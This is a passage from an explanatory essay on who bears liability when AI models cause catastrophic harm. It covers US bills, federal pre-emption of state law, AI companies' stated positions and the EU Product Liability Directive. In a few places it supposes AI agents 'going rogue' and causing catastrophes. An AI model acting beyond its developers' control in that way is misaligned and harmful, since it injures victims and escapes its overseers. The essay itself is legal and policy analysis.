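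The bill would add criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison might influence managers even if their company could never pay for a catastrophe, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets. But it would not reduce the risk that remains when managers do everything the law requires.

At a hearing on September 30, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports little support for new rules among Senator Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel, most of whom stressed competition with China. Hawley spoke of companies that make their products recklessly, and recklessness is harder to prove than negligence.

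### Limits on liability, and the companies' positions

The Trump administration says it wants AI companies to be liable, but under existing law, which mostly means negligence. The policy is therefore less strict than it sounded when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful developers must be.

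It is also hard to reconcile with the White House's own framework from March 2026. The Fulcrum reports that the framework opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability. If developers were never responsible for misuse by third parties, the law would go well beyond rejecting strict liability, because it would protect even a developer that had ignored a cheap safeguard against bioweapons, which negligence law does not.

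The RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would give developers a narrower immunity, covering some claims over errors that occur when professionals use AI to serve clients. It would not block state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or uses outside that professional work. It would mainly affect cases such as a doctor's mistaken diagnosis and would leave liability unchanged for most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

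Congress could also prevent strict liability by overriding state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had defended a moratorium, arguing that different liability rules in different states would slow innovation and burden small developers. Weil replied that strict liability causes less of this trouble than regulation because it doesn't give companies lists of requirements that differ from state to state. He is right about precautions, but the ARCH Act and SB 358 differ in which victims, harms and companies they cover, so a developer facing both would still need lawyers who understood each.

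The ARCH Act could lead to disputes over state authority even if only one state adopted it. It would apply whenever people in that state could use the model, apparently even if the catastrophe happened elsewhere. A family in Ohio might try to sue under another state's Act over deaths in Ohio, and the developer would argue that no state may set the rules for the whole country.

A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Trahan released the CLAIM Act four months later. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft's ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ARCH Act fits that description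 because it singles out the development of frontier models, but negligence law probably does not, because it applies to everyone. A ban worded like this could therefore block strict liability while leaving negligence in place, and might also suspend disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

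Two Senate drafts would write a duty of care into federal law. The first, from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, and would let states offer more protection (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The second, from September, would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that override covered liability statutes, states could not go beyond the federal duty of care, and victims would still bear the risk that remains even when developers and deployers take due care.

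The leading companies have mostly given public support to safety rules that apply before a model is released. Anthropic proposed a federal law in October 2026. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the law would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep their systems secure. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A developer whose model passed would not pay for the remaining risk unless another law required it to.

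OpenAI told Roll Call that it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", a position compatible with either liability rule. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House document stating that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but that would not be enough for a victim to collect damages.

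### The European directives

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with special rules for proving fault in AI cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harmful output. These rules would have helped someone harmed because a developer skipped a safety test, much as the reasoning in the *Zuchowicz* overdose case might, but not someone harmed by a careful developer's system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators.

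The new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts have disagreed about whether software is one. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

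The directive protects people who never consented to the risk, because bystanders can claim as well as customers and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes them. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. If a hacked power station caught fire and burned down a family's house, the family could claim, but the power company could not, and neither could a business in Hugging Face's position.

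The directive makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence despite a court order. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The malfunction rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that it leads to a finding of defect instead of negligence.

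A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it controlled the product. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can show that doing so is in the public interest. Where the defence applies, developers don't have to pay the first victims of a new kind of failure, who have the most to gain from strict liability. A developer would have a good chance of using it if no existing test could have revealed how its model behaved.

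The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could protect some publishers of open weights. It does not require insurance. Although its liability is nominally strict, a European hurt by a carefully developed model could go uncompensated because the model was as safe as the public expected, or because its flaw could not have been discovered at the time.
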